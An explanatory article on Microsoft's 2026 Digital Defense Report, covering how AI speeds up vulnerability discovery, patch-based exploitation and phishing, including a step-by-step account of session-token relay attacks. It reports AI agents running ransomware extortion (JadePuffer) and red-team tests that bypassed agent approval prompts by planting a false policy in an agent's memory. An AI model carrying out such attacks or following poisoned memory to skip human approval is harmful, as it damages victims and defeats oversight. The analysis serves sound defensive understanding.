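# Microsoft's October 2026 Digital Defense Report on AI and cyberattacks

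## What Microsoft published and what its data cover

The Microsoft Digital Defense Report is an annual account of the cyberattacks that Microsoft's security staff have observed, with advice on defending against them. Microsoft (2026) released the 2026 edition, *Decoding emergence*, on 1 October 2026. It covers July 2025 through June 2026 unless otherwise noted, and its year-on-year comparisons use the previous twelve months. The report discusses crime, espionage and national policy, but its most prominent message is a warning that artificial intelligence is shortening parts of a cyberattack from days to minutes, and that attackers are benefiting from this before defenders do.

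Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, and Mike Yeh, a deputy general counsel, signed the opening statement. Cox (2026), in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*, introduced the report on the company's security blog the same day. It has 103 pages, according to Ctrl+Alt+Azure's *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026*, a podcast episode about it. Between a short introduction and an appendix stand four chapters:

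- AI (22 pages): how attackers use AI, how organisations can secure their own AI systems, and how those systems become targets.
- The threat landscape (31 pages): state-backed groups, the ways in which intrusions begin, and detection.
- Cybercrime (19 pages): stolen identities, the misuse of legitimate access, and ransomware, the malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
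- Resilience (18 pages): software supply chains, critical infrastructure and government policy.

The series predates the current interest in AI. Microsoft called the previous edition its sixth in the launch post, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, so this one is the seventh. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) traces the series back further, to an annual Security Intelligence Report that Microsoft used to publish.

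### The warning

In the opening statement, Cox and Yeh write that AI has "compressed the security cycle from days to minutes". "Security cycle" is a loose term, but press accounts of the later chapters make it more specific. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports that it refers to what attackers do once they are inside a victim's systems: finding passwords, spreading to other machines and copying data out. *Microsoft warnt* (2026), from the German technology site WinFuture, lists the same tasks but reports only that AI can shorten them to minutes, not that it usually does. Neither account gives a measured average.

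Microsoft's wording varies between minutes and seconds. In a companion article by Microsoft (2026), dated the same day as the report, the executives Tanmay Ganacharya and Wes Malaby write that AI is compressing portions of the attack chain "from days to seconds". Either figure describes only portions of the chain, so a criminal group that needs three weeks to choose a victim and find a way in still can't complete a whole attack in a few hours.

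Microsoft also warns that AI reduces the time, money and expertise needed for an attack, WinFuture reports, so both experienced hackers and less skilled criminals can attack faster and on a larger scale. Defenders may eventually benefit in similar ways, but Microsoft judges that attackers have the advantage for now, partly because organisations take longer to fix a flaw in their software than someone with AI takes to find it.

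The last part of the warning, about autonomy, is the easiest to overstate. An AI agent is a language model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. Cox and Yeh write that such systems "are beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". Coker writes that attackers are starting to move to fully autonomous attacks, and gives the example of JadePuffer, a campaign that researchers identified in July 2026. WinFuture, covering the same report, says that fully autonomous attacks are not yet a reality. Microsoft's *CISO Cheat Sheet* (2026), a digest for security chiefs that a Microsoft employee posted in November, partly reconciles the two accounts. It describes JadePuffer as the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion, but adds that the volume of such activity remains low and that people still give meaningful direction to most of the complex intrusions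 observed.

Microsoft's researchers see the problem with AI-assisted attacks as one of scale and speed. "None of these represent new attack methods", they write in a passage that Coker quotes. The company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, says AI sharply reduces the work needed to find and exploit existing attack paths. That is still serious, because much of defence depends on responding quickly enough. For example, an analyst who reads an alert the morning after it appears has time to act if the intruder needs four days to reach the important files, but is too late if the intruder needs only twenty minutes.

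### The stages of an attack

Following an ordinary attack from start to finish helps show which parts AI is speeding up. In this example, a criminal group wants to extort money from a manufacturing firm.

The group first studies the firm and prepares its materials. Microsoft wrote in an April blog post, *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), that AI helps attackers discover a target's infrastructure and create false personas faster, which shortens the time between choosing a victim and making first contact. It added that attackers also use AI to forge documents and write polished cover stories.

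The next step is initial access, in which the group first gets into the firm's systems, commonly in one of two ways. It may send an employee a phishing message, which imitates a trusted sender and leads the employee to give up a password or run a malicious file. Or it may use a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, in a system the firm exposes to the internet. According to Coker, Microsoft says attackers use AI for both. They use models to look for vulnerabilities in source code, compiled programs and the systems that run AI models, and to tailor phishing messages to large numbers of recipients. They also use AI to generate custom malware, which they may use at this stage or any later one.

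The group now controls one machine or account, but rarely the one it wants. It searches for saved passwords, access keys, and the session tokens that keep a browser signed in, then uses these credentials to move from system to system (known as lateral movement) until it reaches the important servers or administrator accounts. Microsoft lists both the credential search and lateral movement among the tasks that AI can cut from days to minutes. They involve a lot of searching files for passwords and testing which machines those passwords open, so software that reads quickly and runs continuously could plausibly help most here. Coker reports that these campaigns, when run by sophisticated attackers, are highly customised and need little human intervention.

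The next stage is exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's systems, which is also on the list. In the final stage, extortion, the group encrypts the firm's files, threatens to publish the copied data, or does both, and demands payment. Microsoft cites JadePuffer as its example of an AI agent carrying an attack through to this stage.

Many attacks don't follow this order. Spies usually have no reason to reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, and may want to keep their access for months. According to WinFuture's account of Microsoft's findings, state-backed groups also differ in where they use AI. Chinese groups use it to search for vulnerabilities. Russian groups use AI-generated tools and "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from a description in ordinary language. North Korean groups use it to create false identities, manipulate people, develop malware and manage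 their attack servers.

### How much Microsoft can see

Microsoft bases much of the report on telemetry, the security data its products and services send back to it. Microsoft (2025) listed the sources in the previous edition as endpoints (computers and other devices at the edge of a network), cloud services and the systems that check who is signing in. The data come from business products such as Azure and Microsoft 365 and consumer ones such as Xbox and Bing, according to Virtualization Review. Microsoft (2026) gives the current daily totals on the report's web page, and most have changed little since the previous edition.

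| Microsoft's figures | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Security signals processed per day | over 100 trillion | over 165 trillion |
| Emails screened per day | 5 billion | 5.2 billion |
| New malware files blocked per day | 4.5 million | 4.7 million |
| Identity risk detections analysed per day | 38 million | about 31 million |
| Full-time equivalent security engineers | 34,000 | 35,000 |

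The number of signals, which Microsoft lists first, is the least informative figure in the table about attackers. Microsoft reports 165 trillion signals a day, or almost two billion a second. Malware blocks and identity risk detections (sign-ins or account behaviour suggesting that someone other than the owner is using the account) together make up about 36 million events a day, a tiny share of that total. Between the two editions, the number of signals rose by about 65%, while malware blocks rose by 4% and identity risk detections fell by 18%. The growth in signals therefore cannot be used to measure growth in attacks. It may reflect more customers, more products reporting, or a different way of counting.

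Microsoft (2026) says on the report's web page that its ranking of countries shows where "customers are most frequently impacted". The United States comes first with 25.5% of the total, Coker reports, followed by Israel with 7.6%, Ukraine with 4.8% and Taiwan with 3.9%. Part of the American share must come from the number of American customers. An organisation that buys its email, cloud computing and security software from other companies will add little or nothing to these data. Microsoft does have an unusually wide view within its customer base, which is very useful for counting common events such as phishing emails.

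### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Microsoft's report draws on telemetry, investigations of individual break-ins, red-team tests, and findings that other organisations had already published. When a striking number appears in the report or in coverage of it, it is worth checking which of these sources it came from.

Telemetry is good for measuring frequencies and trends, such as whether one technique accounts for a larger share of detected attacks than it did a year earlier. It excludes attacks that the sensors miss, and it does not show whether a person or a model wrote a detected phishing email, so the data alone are rarely enough to determine whether AI caused a change.

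Investigators see fewer attacks but in far more detail. When they reconstruct a break-in, they can establish how the intruder entered, what the intruder did next and how long each step took. Microsoft's cheat sheet gives the example of Storm-1175, a ransomware group (the company uses names of this form for groups it has not fully identified). In at least one case, the group deployed ransomware within 24 hours of exploiting a flaw in a web-facing system. However, "as little as 24 hours" is the fast end of a range, and investigated cases are not representative of all attacks, because most are attacks that at least partly succeeded and that the target organisation noticed.

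Mixing incident-response data with telemetry can mislead. In the previous edition, Microsoft stated that 28% of the breaches its incident responders had investigated began with phishing or social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access. Coker cites telemetry from the new report in which phishing accounted for 7% of incidents in 2025 and social engineering for 15%, or 22% together. The combined share for 2026 is 30%, a rise of eight percentage points. Comparing that 30% with the previous edition's 28% would show a rise of only two points. The pools of incidents, the definitions, or both may differ, so only the comparison within a single data set means much.

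The red team's tests show whether an attack can work at all. According to Microsoft's cheat sheet, people in the team's tests of AI agents ignored prompts asking them to approve an agent's actions, and in other tests the team bypassed the prompts by planting a false policy in the agent's memory. These results are good evidence that human approval is an unreliable safeguard, but they don't show how often criminals exploit this weakness. Laboratory trials of AI models have a similar limit. In one trial in the report, two models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, but the network had no defenders.

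Several of the report's most important findings come from other organizations. The AI company Anthropic reported the espionage campaign that the report cites as an early example of AI helping to orchestrate an attack. The security company Sysdig documented JadePuffer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models against a simulated corporate network. The count of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited comes from a catalogue kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Repeating these findings adds no new observations to them, though Microsoft says it has also seen intrusions that share elements with the JadePuffer case.

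Microsoft's enormous daily totals support its account of how attackers get in, but its claims about AI agents running attacks rest far more on individual cases and laboratory trials, many of them done outside Microsoft.

### What is new since the 2025 report

Microsoft had already given some of these warnings in the 2025 edition, which said attackers were using generative AI to scale up social engineering, automate lateral movement, look for vulnerabilities and evade security controls in real time. It also said that "AI-powered agents are now capable of adapting their tactics on the fly". It warned that AI systems had themselves become targets, through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and the poisoning of training data. The report also described defensive uses of AI, such as detecting new threats and cutting response times from hours to moments.

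The 2026 report gives AI much more prominence than the 2025 edition did. The 2025 edition had two parts, on threats and on defences, with a few pages on AI in each. AI came eighth and ninth in its list of ten takeaways about threats, well below multifactor sign-in. In 2026 AI has the opening chapter and the first two of the ten takeaways. In 2025 Microsoft's executives wrote that the adoption of AI "benefits both sides". They still expect it to help defenders, but they now add that attackers have benefited first.

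The more substantial change is that general statements about autonomous attacks now come with dates and cases. According to Microsoft's cheat sheet, AI helped orchestrate a campaign between September and November 2025, the one that Anthropic reported. Models completed whole attacks in laboratories between April and June 2026, and autonomous attacks appeared in the real world in July 2026. The reporting year closed just before July, so the report's yearly figures do not cover the development that Microsoft treats as the most significant.

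## Finding and exploiting software flaws faster

Before a software flaw can harm anyone, someone has to find it and build a working attack from it (weaponisation), and an attacker has to reach a machine whose owner hasn't yet installed a fix. Microsoft argues in its report that AI has made finding and weaponising flaws much faster, while organisations still take weeks to install fixes. Most counts of flaws rely on a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each reported flaw a number. A listed flaw is also called "a CVE".

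### How a model finds a flaw

Many vulnerabilities arise because a program accepts data that its programmer didn't expect. For example, a program might reserve room for a name of 100 characters and then copy in whatever the user sends. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one can make the machine run the attacker's instructions. Someone with the source code can look for such flaws by tracing data from where outsiders supply it to where the program uses it, and checking for missing safeguards. A language model can do the same across far more code than a person has time to read.

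Older automated tools already did part of this work. Some search code for known dangerous patterns, and others, called fuzzers, feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Both struggle with logic errors. For example, an online shop might check that a customer has logged in before it displays an invoice, but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. The program doesn't crash, and every line works as written. To notice the mistake, a reader has to work out what the programmer intended, perhaps from nearby functions that do make the check.

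Models can now do some of this. TechRadar's *This is the tip of the iceberg* reports that Google's threat researchers found attackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. The flaw bypassed two-factor authentication, and the attackers probably meant to use it against many installations of a popular open-source administration tool. TechRadar calls the case the first on record. It also notes that a model can connect an exception that a developer wrote into the code with the security rule it affects.

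Most commercial software reaches customers as a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the programmer's comments or names. A decompiler can turn those instructions back into something like source code, but the result is hard to read. An AI model can go through it, guess what each function does and look for missing checks. Wrong guesses add errors, but the method lets outsiders examine programs whose source code the vendor keeps private.

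A suspected flaw often turns out to be harmless, for instance because an earlier part of the program has already removed the dangerous input. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH, the company's system for finding flaws, which checks its findings before reporting them. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *Defense at AI Speed*, MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents. Some audit the code, some debate the findings, some remove duplicates, and some try to prove that an attacker could exploit what remains. The system found 16 of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in May 2026.

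Microsoft (2026) wrote of those May fixes that advanced models were finding more problems in code its staff had already studied closely, and that most of these problems belonged to well-understood categories. This fits Microsoft's view that AI has changed the speed and scale of attacks more than their methods.

### Why a patch is also a disclosure

A patch replaces part of a program. Anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them function by function to see what changed. If the new version of a function rejects names longer than 100 characters and the old one accepted them, the old one probably mishandled long names. An attacker then knows where the flaw is and roughly what input triggers it, and can build an attack for machines that still run the old version.

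Microsoft's red team says that "a patch is also a disclosure", according to the company's cheat sheet. Even if the vendor leaves the flaw out of its release notes, the update still contains the changed instructions. The report concludes that how quickly organisations install patches now matters more than whether patches exist.

Attackers compared versions in this way long before language models existed, but the work was slow and required specialists. A large update changes many functions, and most of the changes may be unrelated to security. A model can sort the changes, explain what a suspicious one does and draft an attack to test. *Почти 40000 CVE за полгода* (Antipov, 2026) lists analysing fixes and comparing program versions among attackers' uses of AI. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework designed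 to analyse security patches and generate exploits, the programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw.

Laboratory tests suggest that AI can exploit even flaws that vendors consider unlikely targets. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw it fixes. Thrive's *570 flaws, three zero days and the AI that found them* quotes Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable on tests by Anthropic's red team, in which the model Mythos Preview produced demonstration exploits for 13 of 14 known vulnerabilities rated "less likely" or "unlikely". The tests undermine any rating that treats technical difficulty as protection. They can't establish Thrive's conclusion that Microsoft's ratings no longer predict real-world risk, because they covered only 14 flaws in a laboratory and criminals may still ignore most of the flaws they could exploit.

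Some flaws become public before a patch is available. The Stack's *Defender under attack, HTTP/2 bomb and other record Patch Tuesday notes* describes a researcher, posting as "Chaotic Eclipse", who published a new flaw in Microsoft's Defender security software, along with a demonstration attack for Windows, hours after the company released its monthly fixes. Customers who had installed all of that day's fixes were still vulnerable.

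### What the published intervals measure

Microsoft's cheat sheet gives several figures for how fast attackers now move. The intervals they measure start and end at different events, so it makes no sense to add them or treat them as versions of the same measurement.

The median time from a vulnerability's "discovery in the wild" to its weaponisation is below 24 hours. DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the figure as "well below 24 hours". "In the wild" usually describes attacks outside a laboratory, so the phrase is odd here, where no working attack exists yet. The interval most likely begins when someone first spots the flaw outside the vendor's own testing.

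A median like this can only include vulnerabilities that somebody weaponised, because the others have no end point, so it doesn't mean that attackers have a tool for the typical CVE within a day. The interval may also end before anyone has used the tool against a victim.

According to the cheat sheet, the time between public disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers has shrunk to "single-digit days". This figure is less precise than the 24-hour median but more useful to administrators, who usually learn of a flaw when it becomes public and need to know how soon attacks will begin.

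The median time from the start of a container to the first attempt to exploit it was 5.3 hours. A container is a packaged application that runs in its own compartment on a shared machine, often in the cloud. Microsoft's web page for the report labels its cloud figure an "average time", which can differ greatly from a median. Attackers scan the internet continuously, and many of the attacks they try are old. The 5.3 hours therefore measures how soon attackers first try to exploit a newly started system, but not how soon they get in or how long a newly disclosed flaw goes unexploited.

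The cheat sheet also draws on CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Between November 2025 and May 2026, CISA added more than 110 vulnerabilities, or about 16 a month, most of them within a week of disclosure. CISA needs evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw, so the attacks began before the listing dates. The catalogue also includes zero-days, which attackers were using before any fix existed, so faster patching wouldn't have prevented the first attacks on those.

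Organisations take much longer to fix flaws than attackers take to exploit them. DIGIT, citing Microsoft's findings, reports that organisations can need 30 to 60 days to fix critical vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) cites a median of 87 days for flaws with evidence of attacks, which owners have the strongest reason to fix quickly.

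### The Langflow flaw

An attack in March 2026 shows how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw after it is disclosed. Langflow is a popular open-source program for building AI agents, with more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 17 March, a critical vulnerability in Langflow, CVE-2026-33017, became public. It let attackers run programs on an exposed Langflow server without logging in.

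Researchers at Sysdig, the company that documented JadePuffer, had set up honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit the flaw came within 20 hours of disclosure, and that an attacker first succeeded in copying out sensitive data shortly before hour 25. An organisation that took the full 24 hours to apply an emergency patch would have finished after the first attempt and less than an hour before the first theft.

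SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) explains that the attackers built working exploits from the description in the security advisory, the notice that warns users about the flaw, without having to compare versions of the program. They scanned automatically for vulnerable servers, used custom scripts, and went after valuable data such as the keys that let programs use other online services. A server for building AI agents may hold many such keys, so one break-in can give attackers access to several other systems.

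The case is good evidence that attackers moved quickly but weaker evidence of AI's role, because a skilled person could also turn a detailed advisory into a script in less than a day. The attackers were searching widely enough to find the honeypots, so they very likely reached real servers too, but the honeypots can't show how many organisations lost data.

### How much an earlier attack costs

An example with invented numbers shows why a few days matter. A company has 1,000 servers with the same vulnerability. It starts patching when the fix comes out and patches about 71 servers a day for 14 days. Each day that a server stays unpatched while attacks are under way counts as one server-day of exposure.

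If exploitation starts on day 10, about 286 servers are still unpatched. That number falls steadily to zero over the remaining four days, averaging 143, so the exposure is about 571 server-days. If exploitation starts on day 2, about 857 servers are unpatched, and the number takes 12 days to reach zero. The average is about 429, so the exposure is about 5,143 server-days. Starting eight days earlier makes the exposure nine times as large because attackers have more targets and more time.

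The general formula is N × (T − s)² ÷ 2T, where N is the number of servers, T is the number of days needed to patch them all, and s is the day exploitation begins. The table also shows results for companies that patch more slowly.

| Days to patch all 1,000 servers (invented) | Server-days, attacks from day 10 | Server-days, attacks from day 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 571 | 5,143 | 9.0 |
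| 28 | 5,786 | 12,071 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 20,833 | 28,033 | 1.3 |

Faster exploitation has the largest proportional effect on companies that patch quickly. In this example, a company that patches within two weeks avoids most of the danger when attacks start on day 10, but not when they start on day 2. A company that takes 60 days to patch is badly exposed either way. The earlier start raises its exposure by only about a third, though its total exposure is still by far the highest.

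Real schedules are often closer to the slower rows. Windows Forum's *Microsoft's 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. If installations continued at the same rate, updating the whole sample would take more than 28 days.

Attackers can reach some servers more easily than others, so the number of server-days doesn't directly measure the risk of a break-in. If only 100 of the 1,000 servers can be reached from the internet and the company patches those first, it finishes them in about a day and a half, before attacks begin in either scenario. The remaining 900 would then be at risk mainly from an intruder already inside the network.

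### How many vulnerabilities there are

Microsoft's two CVE figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile. The article accompanying the report gives nearly 40,000 for the first half of the year, while the cheat sheet estimates 72,000 for the whole year. If both were right, the second half would bring only about 32,000, a fall of a fifth, even though Microsoft was warning of acceleration. The 72,000 figure is most likely an older forecast, made before the first half was over.

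Another forecast for the year was too low. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, had predicted 66,000 CVEs, a total that the list passed in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Official figures help explain why. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports from CISA that submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database were a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year before. The 2025 total was 48,150, so growth of a third would have produced about 64,000. The pace then increased, with Google's count of disclosures rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

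Microsoft's article also describes the year as "on track to roughly double", but twice 40,000 is 80,000, which is 66% more than the 2025 total. By mid-November, the 2026 total was more than twice the 2025 figure according to both counts in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Period or forecast | CVEs | Who counted or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | CVE.ICU, a tracking site |
| Forecast for 2026 | 66,000 | FIRST |
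| Estimate for 2026 | 72,000 | Microsoft |
| January to June 2026 | nearly 40,000 | Microsoft |
| 2026 up to September | over 67,000 | CISA |
| September projection for 2026 | 96,000 | Experts, in Greig's account |
| 2026 up to 13 November | 100,222 | VulnCheck, a security company |
| 2026 up to 14 November | 97,664 | CVE.ICU |

Microsoft's warning about the volume of disclosed flaws was, if anything, too mild. Microsoft's figures for the first half of the year and Google's for July and August add up to about 61,000 disclosures by the end of August. At August's pace, the total would have reached the estimate of 72,000 around the end of September, just as Microsoft was publishing its report. By mid-November, VulnCheck's count was 39% above that estimate. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reports that disclosures had passed 100,000.

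Microsoft's own products show the same growth. The company fixed 1,130 CVEs in its monthly releases in 2025, according to Tenable's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday 2025 Year in Review*. *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem* (Selden, 2026) gives 1,413 for October 2026 alone and 1,093 for November.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register, as Cornelißen quotes, that AI-assisted searching is behind "a majority of what we're seeing". This is his expert judgement, and it is harder to attribute flaws directly. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic, which runs a flaw-finding programme called Glasswing. Cornelißen attributes the rest to the many other researchers and companies that search code with AI tools.

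The CVE count can rise without software becoming less secure. Antipov notes that AI lets people check huge amounts of code and find errors that might otherwise have stayed hidden for a long time. The count also depends on a few prolific sources. Greig reports that many of this year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink.

### Whether attackers are exploiting more of them

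Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published a day before Microsoft's report, is the best outside check on Microsoft's claims about exploitation. According to Greig, its main result is that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6.

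That is a large rise, but disclosures grew faster. The 127 exploited flaws of 2025 were about 0.26% of that year's CVEs, and the 141 in 2026 are about 0.23% of the roughly 61,000 published by the end of August. VulnCheck finds a higher share, about 1.4%, presumably because it counts exploitation more broadly, but Cornelißen reports that this share has also stayed stable. If the share holds while the total doubles, defenders will have twice as many exploited flaws to deal with and will have to find them among twice as many disclosed flaws.

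The rise mostly involves flaws that were already public. Google's researchers attribute it to "rapid, targeted weaponization of high-risk exploits" rather than to a large number of zero-days. This is what we would expect from the red team's argument about patches. CyberScoop found a similar pattern when Microsoft released 974 fixes at once, a record at the time. Only two of the flaws were zero-days under active attack, and Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative wrote that his team had not yet seen a matching spike in active exploits.

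Google is more careful about whether AI is the cause. Its researchers say attackers may find it easier to use AI on version differences, advisories and published demonstration code than to look for new flaws. Coker says AI is likely linked to the rise in break-ins through public-facing applications, but this is also a guess. Neither has a count of exploits that AI wrote.

Flaws found by defenders can help attackers once they are disclosed. An autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found one such flaw, CVE-2026-1731, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed more malware. Finding the flaw was still useful, since somebody else might have found it and kept quiet, but customers had only days to act on the warning.

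AI also seems to find more serious flaws than people do. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that flaws found by AI more often allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine over a network. Even so, most publicly catalogued flaws (CVEs) never matter to most organisations. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found for Microsoft that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of CVEs.

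### Why unpatched flaws may rise before they fall

Microsoft's report predicts that the number of known but unpatched vulnerabilities will rise sharply for several years before it eventually declines. This can happen even if defenders have the same AI tools as attackers, because the tools may speed up finding flaws more than fixing them. Suppose a hypothetical organisation learns of 100 flaws a month and fixes 100. If better tools raise discoveries to 200 a month and fixes to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a month. It shrinks only when the organisation fixes more flaws each month than it learns of.

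Finding software flaws is easier to speed up than fixing them. A company can search faster by running more copies of a model on more code, and each flaw only has to be found once. To fix it, the vendor has to write a patch that breaks nothing else, and then every customer has to test the patch, schedule a restart of the affected machines and install it. Some customers will be running old equipment that the vendor no longer supports.

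The evidence suggests that most of the delay is now on the customers' side. Microsoft's 1,413 fixes in one month show that a large vendor can greatly increase its output. A single Windows update can carry hundreds of fixes, so the work of installing them doesn't grow in proportion to their number. An organisation with products from many smaller vendors benefits less from this, since it has to track and install each update separately.

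The predicted decline is harder to test. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) also predicts, for Google, that developers will eventually use these tools routinely and produce code that is harder to exploit, but calls the transition a "critical window of risk". The reasoning is that existing software contains a limited number of flaws, and that developers will catch most new ones before release. However, in May, models were still finding more flaws in code that Microsoft had already studied closely, so the supply isn't close to running out. Selden adds that AI is speeding up how quickly code is written. If that introduces flaws faster than developers catch them, the backlog could keep growing for longer than Microsoft expects.

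Flaws can also stay useful to attackers long after they are disclosed. DIGIT reports that 58% of the detections linked to the five leading CVEs Microsoft examined involved a single vulnerability disclosed in 2020.

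## Phishing and impersonation

Attackers don't need a software flaw if they can get an employee to give them a working login. Microsoft says attackers heavily exploit people to gain initial access, through techniques such as phishing, impersonation and ClickFix (in which victims run the attacker's program themselves). It says these methods "remain effective even as AI changes their speed, scale, and personalization".

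In a phishing operation, attackers choose targets, write a lure (the message meant to persuade them), set up a fake page, capture what victims enter there, and use the accounts they gain. AI helps most with researching targets and writing lures. Criminals had already automated much of the rest or could rent it from other criminals.

### Choosing targets and writing the lure

Criminals once had to choose between sending one generic phishing message to a million addresses and studying one person to write a message that person would believe. If the research and writing took half an hour per target, one criminal could prepare 80 messages in a 40-hour week. A program that needed 30 seconds per target could prepare 80 in 40 minutes.

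A language model with web access can find out someone's job, colleagues and employer's suppliers, then write a message in the right language that mentions them. Microsoft says attackers use AI to adapt messages to local languages and specific roles, partly with data collected from the web. This makes spelling mistakes and odd phrasing, which staff have learned to look for, much less useful as warning signs.

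However, the biggest campaigns that Microsoft described in early 2026 used simpler methods to personalise their messages. In February, attackers sent more than 1.2 million messages to over 53,000 organisations in three days. Their software put the recipient's name or a coded form of the email address into the name of each attachment. A campaign on 17 March sent more than 1.5 million messages to over 179,000 organisations. According to Microsoft, these emails had little or no text in the body, so better writing could not have made them much more effective.

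Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), in its review of the second quarter, describes a June campaign against more than 107,000 people in which one attachment's file name still contained an unfilled placeholder for the date. This suggests that the attackers used a mail-merge program, which inserts names and dates into a fixed template. An AI model may have helped write the template or the program, but the attackers didn't need one to reach that many people.

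### Where the 54% click rate comes from

In its April post, Microsoft repeated the best-known figure on AI and phishing, writing that "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when attackers use AI, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. The company had already published this comparison in its 2025 report. The post calls the difference a 450% increase, but 54 is 4.5 times 12, so the increase is 350%.

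"We are seeing" suggests that Microsoft measured these rates in real attacks. However, both numbers match a 2024 experiment, which is probably their source. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested four kinds of email on 101 participants:

| Who prepared the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
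|---|---|
| Nobody tailored it (generic phishing email) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, working alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting its work | 56% |

The human experts did as well as the AI working alone, so the gap between 12% and 54% measures the benefit of tailoring an email to its recipient, whether a person or an AI does it. A spy agency with skilled writers would save time by using AI but might not get more clicks per email. A criminal who used to send generic messages could get many more clicks.

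The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so the margin of error on the 54% figure is around 20 percentage points either way. The gap between generic and tailored emails is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference between 54% and 56% is not meaningful. The models tested are also two years old, and newer ones may do better.

We also cannot apply these rates to all the phishing that criminals send, because email filters stop many real messages before anyone sees them, and some people who click then notice something is wrong and close the page.

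### How a fake page steals a session

Most phishing emails direct the victim to a web page. In the first quarter of 2026, 78% of the email threats that Microsoft detected relied on links. Like the links, most malicious attachments are used to steal login details. In the second quarter, 94–96% of attacks that used a malicious file either led to a phishing page or displayed a fake sign-in screen on the victim's own device, and the other 4–6% delivered traditional malware.

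Attackers have to keep security scanners away from a phishing page long enough for victims to reach it. They can put a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, in front of the page. An automated scanner may stop there, while the victim takes the test for an ordinary security check. Attackers also send the link as a QR code, because filters that read text may miss an address inside an image. The victim often scans the code with a personal phone, which the employer's security software doesn't monitor.

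AI can help build such pages, but criminals can already rent complete phishing kits with copies of popular sign-in pages. The better kits can also get past ordinary multifactor sign-in, which asks for a code or a tap on a phone as well as a password. They do this by relaying a real sign-in, a method known as "adversary in the middle":

1. The victim follows a link to the attacker's server, which displays what looks like the usual sign-in page.
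2. The victim enters a password, and the server immediately passes it to the real service.
3. The real service asks for the second factor. The server shows this request to the victim, who enters the code or approves the sign-in on a phone.
4. The real service accepts the sign-in and issues a session token, which keeps the browser signed in.
5. The token goes to the attacker's server, because that is the machine the service has been communicating with. The attacker loads it into another browser and opens the account.

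The code and the phone approval worked as designed here. They confirmed that the right person was signing in, but not that the person was on the right site. Passkeys also check the site's address, so they don't work on the fake page.

Resetting the password may not remove the intruder, because the stolen token belongs to a session that is already open. Microsoft says attackers who used one such service could keep signing in as the victim after a reset. The organisation also has to cancel the account's open sessions.

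Another technique, device code phishing, doesn't need a fake sign-in page. Some devices, such as televisions, are awkward to type on, so they show a short code that the owner enters on a computer or phone to sign the device in. An attacker can start this process on their own machine and persuade the victim to enter the code on the genuine page, which signs the attacker's machine in to the victim's account. Microsoft saw early signs of this method in the first quarter, some of it through a criminal service called EvilTokens, but at a smaller scale than the established techniques.

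### Tycoon2FA and its disruption

Tycoon2FA, which appeared in August 2023, sold relayed sign-ins by subscription. Microsoft tracks the group behind it as Storm-1747. Other criminal businesses provided message templates, sent the emails or sold the resulting access, so customers didn't have to know how any of it worked. Microsoft links the service to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations. Subscriptions therefore let unskilled criminals use an advanced technique before AI could have done much to help them.

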